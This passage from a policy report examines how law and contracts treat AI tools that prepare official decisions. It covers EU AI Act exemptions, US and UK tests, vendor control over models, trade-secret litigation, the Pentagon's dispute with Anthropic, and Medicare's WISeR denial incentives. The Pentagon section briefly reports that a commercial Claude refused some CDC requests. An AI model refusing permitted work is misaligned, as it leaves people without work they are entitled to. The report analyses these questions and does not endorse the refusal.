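Meeting one condition is enough for the exemption, and the provider does not have to show separately that the system is harmless. But a system in a listed use that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets a condition. Profiling, as defined in the GDPR and adopted by the Act, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Scoring a welfare claimant is profiling, but scoring a shipping container for customs risk is not. The rule can also protect the staff who make decisions. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions, which might qualify as pattern detection. The tool loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

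The profiling rule excludes most systems that score, rank or flag people from the exemptions. Rotterdam's model could not have qualified, and neither could a typical CV ranker. The systems that could realistically qualify mostly handle text and files, for example by transcribing, translating, searching or summarising.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. Before selling the system, it must write down the intended purpose, why the system falls within a listed use, which condition applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system. The provider and its customers are then free of the duties for high-risk systems. Regulators can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules.

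### What the Commission counts as preparatory

Every system this report covers prepares a decision in the everyday sense, but the Commission uses the word "preparatory" for a much smaller group. The task must come before the assessment begins and have a very low possible effect on it. Software that gives an official general information, such as the legal provisions on a type of benefit, can qualify, but not if it evaluates the particular case or recommends a result.

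The draft distinguishes between two similar chatbots. One answers a case handler's factual questions about a claim for healthcare benefits, such as the claimant's age, and is exempt. The other answers legal questions about whether a particular claimant is eligible for care, and is high-risk even though the handler remains responsible for the decision. A system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is also high-risk, although a person then examines each flagged claim. The Commission reasons that the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or suspension.

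Human involvement does not change a system's classification, because it does not change what the system is for. A provider cannot make a system exempt by adding an instruction that a person must approve every output. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. However, the Commission accepts that the way people work with a system can help to show that its task is procedural or preparatory.

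The draft treats linked systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. Suppose a court uses linked tools that extract the facts from a claim, find similar past cases and propose text for the judgment. The extraction tool alone could be exempt as preparatory, but the combined system is high-risk. The same applies to AI agents that carry out a chain of actions. A component can keep its exemption only if it is truly separable and does not feed into outputs that materially influence the case.

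Summaries are the hardest category. The draft exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, if the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It also exempts a tool that summarises a conversation with a benefits applicant, because the case handler was present and can check the result, and a tool that neutrally summarises asylum interviews. A tool loses this last exemption if it adds something the applicant never said, assesses credibility or connects the statements to the legal rules. The Commission does not list omissions among its examples of what would disqualify such a tool.

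Two of these exemptions rely on a person checking the summary, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that human involvement does not count. Officials also have a strong reason not to check, since reading the full reports would use up the time the summary was meant to save. When the British Home Office introduced its own asylum summaries, specialists checked 0.3 percent of those produced in the first months. EU law would not have applied there, but the same could easily happen at a European agency.

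A provider that advertises how much reading its tool saves would weaken its claim that officials still read the reports. According to the general principles in the European Commission's draft, sales material is part of the evidence of a system's intended purpose, and a disclaimer does not help if the rest of the presentation promotes a high-risk use. However, because the classification follows the intended purpose, a summariser that sometimes unintentionally drops a crucial fact may remain exempt.

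The categories overlap in places. The draft describes a tool that organises CVs into a searchable database as performing a narrow procedural task but cites letter (d), which covers preparatory tasks. It cites both letters for several other examples.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still cited the draft on 12 November.

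### When the high-risk rules start

The duties for the uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and the Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. These dates do not depend on when the standards appear (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of these standards, on quality management (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

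Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. If a provider lawfully sold the first copy of a CV shortlister before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. It is not obvious what counts as a significant change when the provider retrains the software every few months. The Commission's draft gives providers and deployers until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems intended for public authorities into line.

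### Tests in Colorado, California, New York City and the UK

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 has one of the widest tests. It covers systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or essential government services. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in making the decision and could alter the outcome, whether or not it does. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks and pattern detection in terms close to the EU's, but not preparatory tasks. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then began rewriting it, so the 2024 wording shows how wide a test can be but may not reflect what employers there must do today.

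California has two tests. The state privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and businesses must comply from January 2027. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, also cover software that merely facilitates a human decision about a job.

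New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's 2023 rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that gives the score 40 percent of the weight and an interview 60 percent can therefore avoid the law and its audit requirement.

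The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 departs from Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. Organisations may make such decisions more freely than under the EU rules, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

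Colorado's test and the AI Act depend mainly on what a system is for or what it can do, so a provider can apply them before selling it. The GDPR, the UK Act, New York's law and California's privacy rules depend on how people use the output, so they could cover a product at one employer but not at another.

### Two tools under each test

The results below come from applying the wording of each test to two hypothetical tools, and no court has ruled on them. The first tool is the CV shortlister, which shows a recruiter 400 of 10,000 applicants. In this example, she reads all 400 CVs. The second is a language model that condenses a claimant's sickness benefit file into one page, without recommending anything, for an official who can open the full file.

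| Test | CV shortlister | Summary of a benefits file |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | Probably covers the 9,600 hidden applicants; covers the other 400 only if the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking | Outside, if the official makes her own assessment |
| EU AI Act, with the draft guidelines | High-risk, and no exemption because ranking applicants involves profiling | Exempt if neutral and the official reviews the file; high-risk if it suggests a result |
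| Colorado, 2024 wording | Covers all 10,000 | Probably covered, because an omission could alter the outcome, unless it counts as a narrow procedural task |
| California privacy rules | Probably cover the 9,600; cover the 400 only if the recruiter's review falls short | Public agencies are outside; a lender using a similar tool is outside if its employee also analyses other relevant information |
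| California employment rules | Cover all 10,000 | Outside, but a summary of a job interview could be covered |
| New York City | Covered if the ranking alone determines whom she sees | Outside, since this is not a hiring or promotion decision |
| UK | Probably covers the 9,600; the 400 depend on her review | Outside, if the official's involvement is meaningful |

The tests that look for human involvement work fairly well for the hidden applicants, because no human considered their applications. Choosing the cut-off of 400 is not the same as considering someone's application, though an employer might argue that it counts as human involvement. The California rules in particular require analysis of the information relevant to the decision.

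The case could be harder if the software displayed its results differently. Suppose the tool ranks all 10,000 applicants and lets the recruiter open any CV, but she has time for only 400. The same people lose their chance, but the employer can now argue that she was free to consider everyone and decided when to stop. The AI Act and the Colorado wording would cover both versions, because neither text depends on how far down the list she read.

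Summaries fall outside nearly every legal test because they contain no score or recommendation and an official usually reads something before deciding. Colorado's wording comes closest to covering them because it refers to how an output could affect the outcome.

### The arguments for and against a narrow line

Cost is the main argument for limiting the strictest duties to tools that come close to making a decision. Data Protection Report warns that documentation is harder to produce after development than during it. It also notes that an organisation can take on a provider's full obligations by setting up a general-purpose assistant or agent to sift CVs. A small employer might do that in an afternoon but have no staff who could write a conformity assessment.

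A wide test can also catch trivial tools. The Commission's examples of exempt tools include software that schedules interviews, confirms a lawyer's bar membership or sends emails acknowledging applications. A scheduling error could in principle keep someone from getting a job, so a test based only on whether an output is "capable of altering" an outcome needs exceptions. If these tools required the same paperwork as tools that rank people, regulators would have less time for the ones that rank people. A tool closer to the decision may also have only modest effects, as the risk score did in Dane County.

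The argument against a narrow line is that it rewards providers for describing their tools as preparatory. A provider makes the initial classification itself, avoids most compliance costs if exempt, and faces a penalty only if a regulator investigates. Adding a human reviewer can make the description more believable without changing many outcomes, as the CV experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests.

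EU law blocks the most obvious version of this tactic. A provider can't call a ranking tool preparatory if it profiles people, and it can't avoid this rule by putting the ranking in a separate module. The incentive to call a tool preparatory is stronger for text tools. A summariser may produce only neutral summaries when its provider completes the exemption paperwork, then later gain a "suggested next steps" button. The new feature would end the exemption, but someone would have to notice the change.

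The narrow line seems defensible for scheduling and filing tools. It seems weakest for summaries, because their influence depends on what they leave out, which a product description will not reveal. All four items in a provider's self-assessment are descriptions, and none requires evidence of how the tool affects decisions. A provider could gather such evidence with a randomised trial like Dane County's, but under the current draft it would get the same exemption as a provider that hadn't.

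## Who builds the system and who controls it

An agency that buys a preparatory system usually gets only a licence to use it. The vendor can still change how the system scores or summarises cases, and another company may control the language model inside it. The official who signs the decisions may never learn that anything has changed.

### What there is to control

Suppose a benefits agency pays a software company for a tool that scores claims. The tool runs on the company's servers and uses a third firm's language model to read claimants' documents. The table shows who typically controls each part of such a system.

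| Part | Who usually holds it | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor holds the scoring model, and the model maker holds the language model | Send cases in and read the results |
| Training data | The vendor and the model maker, though the agency holds its own past cases | Refuse to let the vendor train on its cases, if the contract allows |
| Threshold | The agency, through a settings screen that opens on the vendor's default | Raise or lower it |
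| Updates | The vendor and the model maker, each on its own schedule | Sometimes delay one |
| Logs | The vendor | Export whatever the software makes available |
| Documentation | The vendor | Read the user manual, and the technical files if the contract or the law entitles it to them |
| Power to switch off | All three: the agency can stop using the tool, the vendor can end the service, and the model maker can withdraw its model | Return to the old procedure, if staff still know it |

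Contracts differ, and an agency that runs the software on its own computers can keep the logs and decline updates. In the arrangement above, the agency firmly controls only the threshold, and even that control is limited because a threshold of 0.70 can select different people after the vendor changes how scores are calculated.

### Decisions the contract leaves out

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart observe that no contract can cover every situation. They divide control over an asset into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the asset's owner. A software contract may cover price and reliability in detail, but the software's owner still makes every choice the contract doesn't mention.

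The theory also explains why ownership of the model affects how good the system becomes. For example, adjusting a fraud score to local conditions might be worth €100,000 to an agency and cost the vendor €20,000. The agency would first have to spend €50,000 collecting data on how past cases turned out, so the project would gain €30,000 overall. But only the vendor can alter the model, so once the data exist, the two sides bargain over the €80,000 left after the vendor's costs. If they split it evenly, the agency gets back only €40,000 of the €50,000 it spent, so it has no reason to start. If the agency owned the model, it could hire anyone to do the work for €20,000 and keep the full gain.

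Conversely, if each agency owns its own copy of the system, the vendor has less reason to improve it, even though a vendor with forty customers could spread the cost of an improvement across all of them. Grossman and Hart conclude that ownership should go to the side whose investment matters more.

If the contract doesn't cover model updates, a vendor can in effect change an agency's policy by updating the model. In a hypothetical agency, 1,000 of 10,000 claimants score above the threshold of 0.70, which is about as many as investigators can handle. The vendor then recalibrates the model on newer data from several customers, and 1,400 claimants score above 0.70. The update has put 400 more people under suspicion, although nobody at the agency decided to be stricter.

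The agency could raise the threshold or investigate only the top 1,000. Either would restore the old list if the update raised every score without changing the order. If the update changed the order, 150 people might replace 150 others in the top 1,000 without changing the monthly totals. To detect this, the agency has to run the old and new versions on the same cases before switching. It can do so only if the vendor keeps both versions available, which the vendor has little reason to do unless the contract requires it.

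The vendor's engineers may not think of recalibration as policy, but they control the outcome because only they can change the model and the contract doesn't specify how.

### When the customer becomes the provider

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, so it needs a rule for customers who change what they bought. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026. A deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

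- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the AI Act's requirements, or if it changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through cases that show how uncertain it can be whether a modification is substantial.

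| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A retailer extends a CV ranker to internal promotions and adds attendance records and video analysis | The retailer probably becomes the provider |
| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings screen | Unclear, though the risks may shift |
| The vendor replaces the language model underneath the ranker | Depends on whether the original assessment anticipated the change |
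| A company builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose system | The company becomes the provider |
| HR staff use the company's general assistant to summarise or compare CVs | Unclear |

Schnurr warns that a low threshold in the last case could turn very many employers into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or commented on the series in which his paper appears, and companies like these have an interest in where the threshold is set. He also notes that vendors can choose how broad to make their first assessment, and the more future changes it covers, the fewer will trigger a new one.

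The rule does not cover some consequential changes. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses one system to score patients' surgical risk and a second, from a different vendor, to raise alarms on the ward. The second system sets its alarm level according to the first one's score. If the first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, this probably does not count as a substantial modification. But the alarms may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm software. A fraud score that feeds another agency's case-management tool could cause the same problem.

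When a customer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider no longer holds that role. It must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. Trade secrets remain protected. The original provider does not have these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An agency that breaches such terms by setting up a general assistant to rank claimants would take on a provider's full duties without the right to the original provider's help. Under a separate part of the Act, the maker of the underlying model must still give some documentation to companies that build on it.

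Makers of general-purpose systems have another reason to write such exclusions. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly useful without consistently ruling out high-risk uses. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

A software vendor that builds on another company's language model rarely becomes responsible for that model. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, a company that adapts a model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a test under which a modification creates a new model if it uses a third as much computing power as the original training. Adapting a model to read benefit claims would normally take far less. One company therefore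 usually remains responsible for the scoring tool and another for the model inside it.

### Trade secrets in court

Courts have had to decide what happens when the person affected by a score wants to see how it works and the vendor refuses. In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision, and mentioned that a tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk to the community. Its maker, Northpointe, kept secret how the tool weighted different factors. Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, because he couldn't check whether the score was accurate.

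In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into his COMPAS score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required each score to come with a written warning that, among other things, the method was secret and nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court itself did not understand COMPAS and that the lawyers could answer few of its questions about it.

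Checking the inputs does not show whether the formula treats them sensibly. A defendant can confirm that his file records two previous arrests without learning whether they moved him from medium to high risk. The ruling relied on the judge having an independent view of the case. The Dane County trial showed that judges can form such a view, but that whether they do has to be tested.

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by a score from EVAAS, software by the company SAS that estimates how much a teacher improves pupils' test results. In 2012 the district set a goal of removing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept its formulas secret from both the teachers and the district. The teachers' expert had more access than any individual teacher would get but still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not correct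 them promptly, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He did not order SAS to reveal its formulas. He reasoned that if a district could not treat teachers fairly while firing them based on secret formulas, it could change its policy and the formulas could stay secret. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as nobody could verify them.

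The two outcomes differ partly because a low score in Houston could lead fairly directly to the loss of a job, while the Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one source among several. The Houston ruling also made the buyer bear the consequences of secrecy, since the buyer could have bargained for disclosure before signing.

Since then, courts have often let an expert or a judge see the protected material while keeping it from the public. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a federal court in New York ordered Northpointe to give data and models behind COMPAS to an expert for people challenging parole refusals, under a confidentiality order. That year a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure on similar terms of the source code for TrueAllele, which analyses mixed DNA samples. In 2022, however, New York's highest court allowed TrueAllele evidence without disclosure of the code. The CJEU ruled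 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company relying on trade secrets must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. In these cases, access came only after someone had gone to court or to a regulator.

### What public contracts reserve

An agency could avoid some of these disputes by securing rights to inspect the system, keep its logs and end the contract. Few governments publish their AI contracts in full, so much of the evidence comes from lawsuits and records requests. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 records requests about six widely used prediction programs to authorities in 23 American states for *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). Almost none of the authorities could provide enough information to evaluate the program. Vendors' secrecy claims were one obstacle, but a larger one was that the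 governments had never recorded what they wanted from the software or how it had performed. An audit clause would have helped these agencies only if they had also decided what to check.

That study and the Houston contract are several years old, and more recent templates are stricter. In March 2025 the European Commission published model clauses for public buyers that cover record-keeping, audits and rights over data, but agencies can choose whether to use them. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to negotiate for ongoing performance tests and terms that make it easier to change suppliers, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. These instructions exempt national security systems. Both documents list terms for buyers to seek, but they don't show what vendors have agreed to.

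Under the AI Act, agencies that deploy high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. If the vendor stores the logs, the agency's access to them also depends on the contract. Article 25 requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider and its own suppliers, but the agency is not a party to it. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for those agreements.

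### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A state can also worry that a supplier keeps too much control over the tools it supplies. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024. Permitted uses include analysing foreign intelligence, which prepares decisions for others to make. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in unusual detail who controlled what.

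The Pentagon controlled more of the system than a typical buyer does. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version before approving it. Anthropic could not see the prompts, read the risk scores that the software logged, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. Its remaining influence came from training the model and from a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

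In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive work.

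The government argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. A senior official, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during fighting. He also said the company had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to exceed its limits. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by MeriTalk, said operational control belonged to the military, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that backs the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company can decline the government's business, but a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool leaves commanders uncertain whether they can rely on it.

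Anthropic replied that its limits reflected what Claude could do safely and reliably, and that military decisions belonged to the department. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. An early analysis by Lawfare concluded that the concerns about the vendor's reliability were real, but that the government's action went beyond what the law authorised.

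Two courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August the California court found one designation unlawful and held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and it conceded that Claude posed no more risk than any other "black box" model. Its main remaining argument was that it distrusted the company.

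On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the statute required no finding of malice, and that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

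On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The September ruling stands for now.

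The majority's reasoning describes a residual right in Grossman and Hart's sense, since whoever trains the next version decides things that no contract lists. But every model maker has that power, so replacing one supplier with another doesn't remove it. Many vendors can also change a system while a customer is using it. The Pentagon's right to test each version and reject it is a more direct protection, but an incomplete one because tests can't cover every situation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model was unpredictable. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had already found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, which Anthropic then worked to fix.

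An "any lawful use" clause leaves any decision the contract does not list to the department, which judges for itself what is lawful. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes giving some of that control to Congress. Lawmakers would prohibit AI in certain sensitive government work by default, then approve individual systems along with the changes officials could make to them. The article acknowledges that a gridlocked Congress may not be able to judge technical proposals. This approval process would also be too slow for the thousands of ordinary scoring and summarising tools that agencies buy.

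### Building in-house or buying

An agency can avoid some of these problems by building its own system. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so it could change the model and end the project without asking a vendor, but it also paid for a system it never adopted. Houston bought EVAAS and didn't have to develop a system, but it had no formula to show a teacher who disputed a score.

A tool that a government builds itself may still depend on a supplier. Britain's AI incubator, a government unit, built Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into categories. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, Consult runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The unit controls how Consult presents the responses to officials, but if OpenAI withdraws or replaces the model, the unit has to test the tool again. British officials call such partnerships "collaborations" rather than procurement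 because they plan to develop the tools further instead of using them off the shelf, but the government needs the same terms on updates and exit as it would in procurement.

By Grossman and Hart's reasoning, buying makes more sense for transcription or translation, where a vendor's work for many customers improves the product for all of them. Building makes more sense for a fraud score, whose quality depends on local records and whose threshold reflects local policy. An agency still needs staff who can maintain what it builds and someone with the authority to change it. Rotterdam controlled its fraud model after taking over from Accenture, but nobody there held final responsibility for it.

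## Who gains from the system and who bears its errors

Rotterdam could recover money when its fraud model flagged someone who had broken the rules. When the model wrongly flagged Pepita Ceelie, she faced months of questions and the city lost some staff time. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, similarly describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as one in which the state benefited from correct accusations while families bore all the harm of false ones. Rotterdam also chose how many people to investigate, although wrong suspicions harmed it far less than they harmed the claimants.

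### Beneficiary analysis step by step

A beneficiary analysis sets out who gains and who loses from everything a system produces, including its mistakes. It has four steps:

1. List the parties. Besides the provider, deployer, decision-maker and affected person, include people outside the case, such as taxpayers or the other applicants for a job.
2. List the outputs and the errors, including false positives and false negatives. Delay needs its own line, since a correct answer can still come too late.
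3. For each combination, write down who gains or loses money, time, rights or information, and where the evidence is. Payment clauses and appeal statistics are good places to start. Mark anything unknown as unknown.
4. Find out who sets the threshold and check what each kind of error costs that party.

An analysis that covers only money will miss some losses. With the Home Office's asylum summaries, for example, the ministry gains time and claimants lose the chance to correct what the caseworker reads, but neither effect would appear in a budget.

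### A vendor that earns money on each denial

Suppose a health insurer hires a company whose software reviews requests for treatment. The insurer pays the company a share *s* of the value *V* of every treatment it denies, and takes the payment back if the patient wins an appeal. A share *a* of denied patients appeal, and a share *r* of the appeals succeed. A wrong denial therefore comes undone with probability *ar*, and the vendor's expected gain from it is

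sV(1 − ar).

If the vendor's share is 10 percent, the treatment costs $5,000, 2 percent of patients appeal and 90 percent of appeals succeed, then *ar* is 1.8 percent and the vendor gains an average of $491 from a wrong denial. A denial that stands earns the vendor $500, so the error costs it $9. The table gives the average result for each outcome, assuming that correct denials always stand.

| Outcome | Vendor receives | Insurer pays | Patient |
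|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | $0 | $5,000 | Gets the treatment |
| Wrong approval | $0 | $5,000 | Has a treatment that does not help |
| Correct denial | $500 | $500 | Avoids that treatment |
| Wrong denial | $491 | $581 | Usually goes without care, or pays the $5,000 |

The insurer saves $4,419 on a wrong denial, and it also writes the contract. If it doesn't ask for tougher terms, no other party to the negotiation has a reason to.

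A vendor can respond to these payments without wanting anyone to go untreated. Suppose one denial in five is wrong, and a second clinician, at $40 a case, would catch every error. Each error found would cost the vendor $200 in review fees and the $491 it would otherwise have earned. A manager could reject the second review as too expensive without ever thinking about patients.

Wrong approvals also benefit doctors, who collect the fee even when a procedure is unnecessary. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) summarises the argument for outside review, which is that paying doctors for each service encourages them to order more.

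The formula leaves out the vendor's reputation and its hopes of renewing the contract, both of which might restrain the vendor. It also treats the appeal rate as fixed, although people with a strong case may be more likely to appeal.

### What this means for the contract

The insurer could add a fine for each denial that a patient overturns. The vendor pays the fine only with probability *ar*, so a fine *F* makes wrong denials unprofitable only if

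F > sV(1 − ar) / ar.

In the example that comes to about $27,000, more than five times the price of the treatment. Few vendors would sign such a contract, and a court might refuse to enforce it. The fine has to be so large because so few errors come to light. If the insurer finds more of them, a much smaller one will do:

| Share of wrong denials that come to light | Fine needed for each |
|---|---|
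| 1.8% (appeals alone) | $27,278 |
| 10% | $4,500 |
| 25% | $1,500 |
| 50% | $500 |

Random checks can do better than that without any fine. Suppose the vendor denies 1,000 requests, 200 of them wrongly. If the insurer takes back its payment only for denials that patients get overturned, it recovers fewer than four payments, and the vendor keeps about $498,000. If an independent clinician instead re-reviews 100 randomly chosen denials and finds 20 wrong, the insurer can cut the whole payment by 20 percent, to $400,000. Under this rule an extra wrong denial earns the vendor nothing on average, because it raises the number of denials and the estimated number of errors by the same amount. However, an estimate from a sample of 100 could easily be off by eight percentage points in either direction, and the insurer has to pay for the re-reviews. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme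 for people over 65, already uses this kind of sampling to recover overpayments from doctors.

A flat fee per review removes the vendor's reward for denying, but the vendor then earns more by reviewing quickly. Reimbursing the vendor's costs removes the incentive to rush but gives it little reason to be efficient. Either arrangement might suit a payer that can check quality and has no great need to cut spending.

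### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare is testing a programme that pays technology companies based on the care they deny. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), one company in each participating state uses AI to review requests for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Since 1 January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington who provide these services have had to either ask for approval in advance, known as prior authorisation, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

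A licensed clinician has to confirm every denial, but that clinician works for or with the vendor, which receives a share of the spending it averts. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal opinion from Congress's audit office, notes that Medicare's ordinary contractors then pay or refuse the claim according to the vendor's decision. CMS pays those contractors for the cost of their own reviews.

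CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the calculation for a refused prior authorisation:

1. CMS takes the average Medicare payment for the service in that state over the previous 12 months, adjusted to current local rates.
2. It subtracts a discount equal to the share of such claims that ordinary contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that vendors don't earn money on savings Medicare was already making.
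3. It multiplies the result by 25 percent.
4. It multiplies again by 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on the vendor's quality score.

The guide in force since May puts the vendors' share at 25 percent. For a service with an average payment of $5,000 and an illustrative discount of 10 percent, a vendor with a good score earns $1,125. CCAGW (2026), a lobby group that campaigns against government waste and opposes WISeR, puts the share at 10 to 20 percent, and many reports repeat that figure.

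#### The safeguards

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the government's defence of the model, which leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. Doctors may resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The vendor receives one payment per patient and service, however many times it refuses the request, and must cover the cost of handling every resubmission. CMS argues that this gives the vendor a reason to decide correctly the first time. The vendor loses its payment if a resubmission within 120 days succeeds, or if the patient or doctor wins an appeal over the claim. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold money or end a vendor's contract.

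Resubmission makes WISeR stricter on vendors than the simple example above. If doctors got 40 percent of wrong denials reversed through resubmission, a vendor's expected gain from each wrong denial would fall from $1,125 to $675, still well above the zero it earns from an approval. This protection depends on doctors persisting after a denial. Appeal rights begin only after the doctor has provided the service and Medicare has denied the claim, so someone has to risk the full price first. Under the guide's wording, a vendor could also keep its payment if the doctor waits more than 120 days and then succeeds with a new request.

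The quality score is a weaker check. According to an information sheet posted by Warren County, New Jersey, vendors "will be financially penalized for inappropriate denials". But the lowest possible score cuts a vendor's payments by only 10 percent. A vendor that drops from the top band to the middle one still earns more overall if its paid denials rise by more than 5.3 percent. For a drop from the top band to the bottom one, the threshold is 11.1 percent. The cut does not increase below a score of 60, so the only further deterrent is the threat of withheld payments or termination. That threat may well matter more to vendors than the cut.

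CMS's own actuary warned that the vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter that wants the model ended.

#### The waste that WISeR is meant to reduce

The government does have a real spending problem in Medicare. *Medicare Program Integrity*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports $34 billion of improper payments in traditional Medicare in 2026, or 7.3 percent of the total. Improper payments include claims with missing paperwork, so the amount lost to fraud or useless treatment is smaller. The services WISeR reviews cost $12.3 billion in 2024, and skin substitutes made up 83 percent of that, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Average spending per skin substitute service rose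 from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200.

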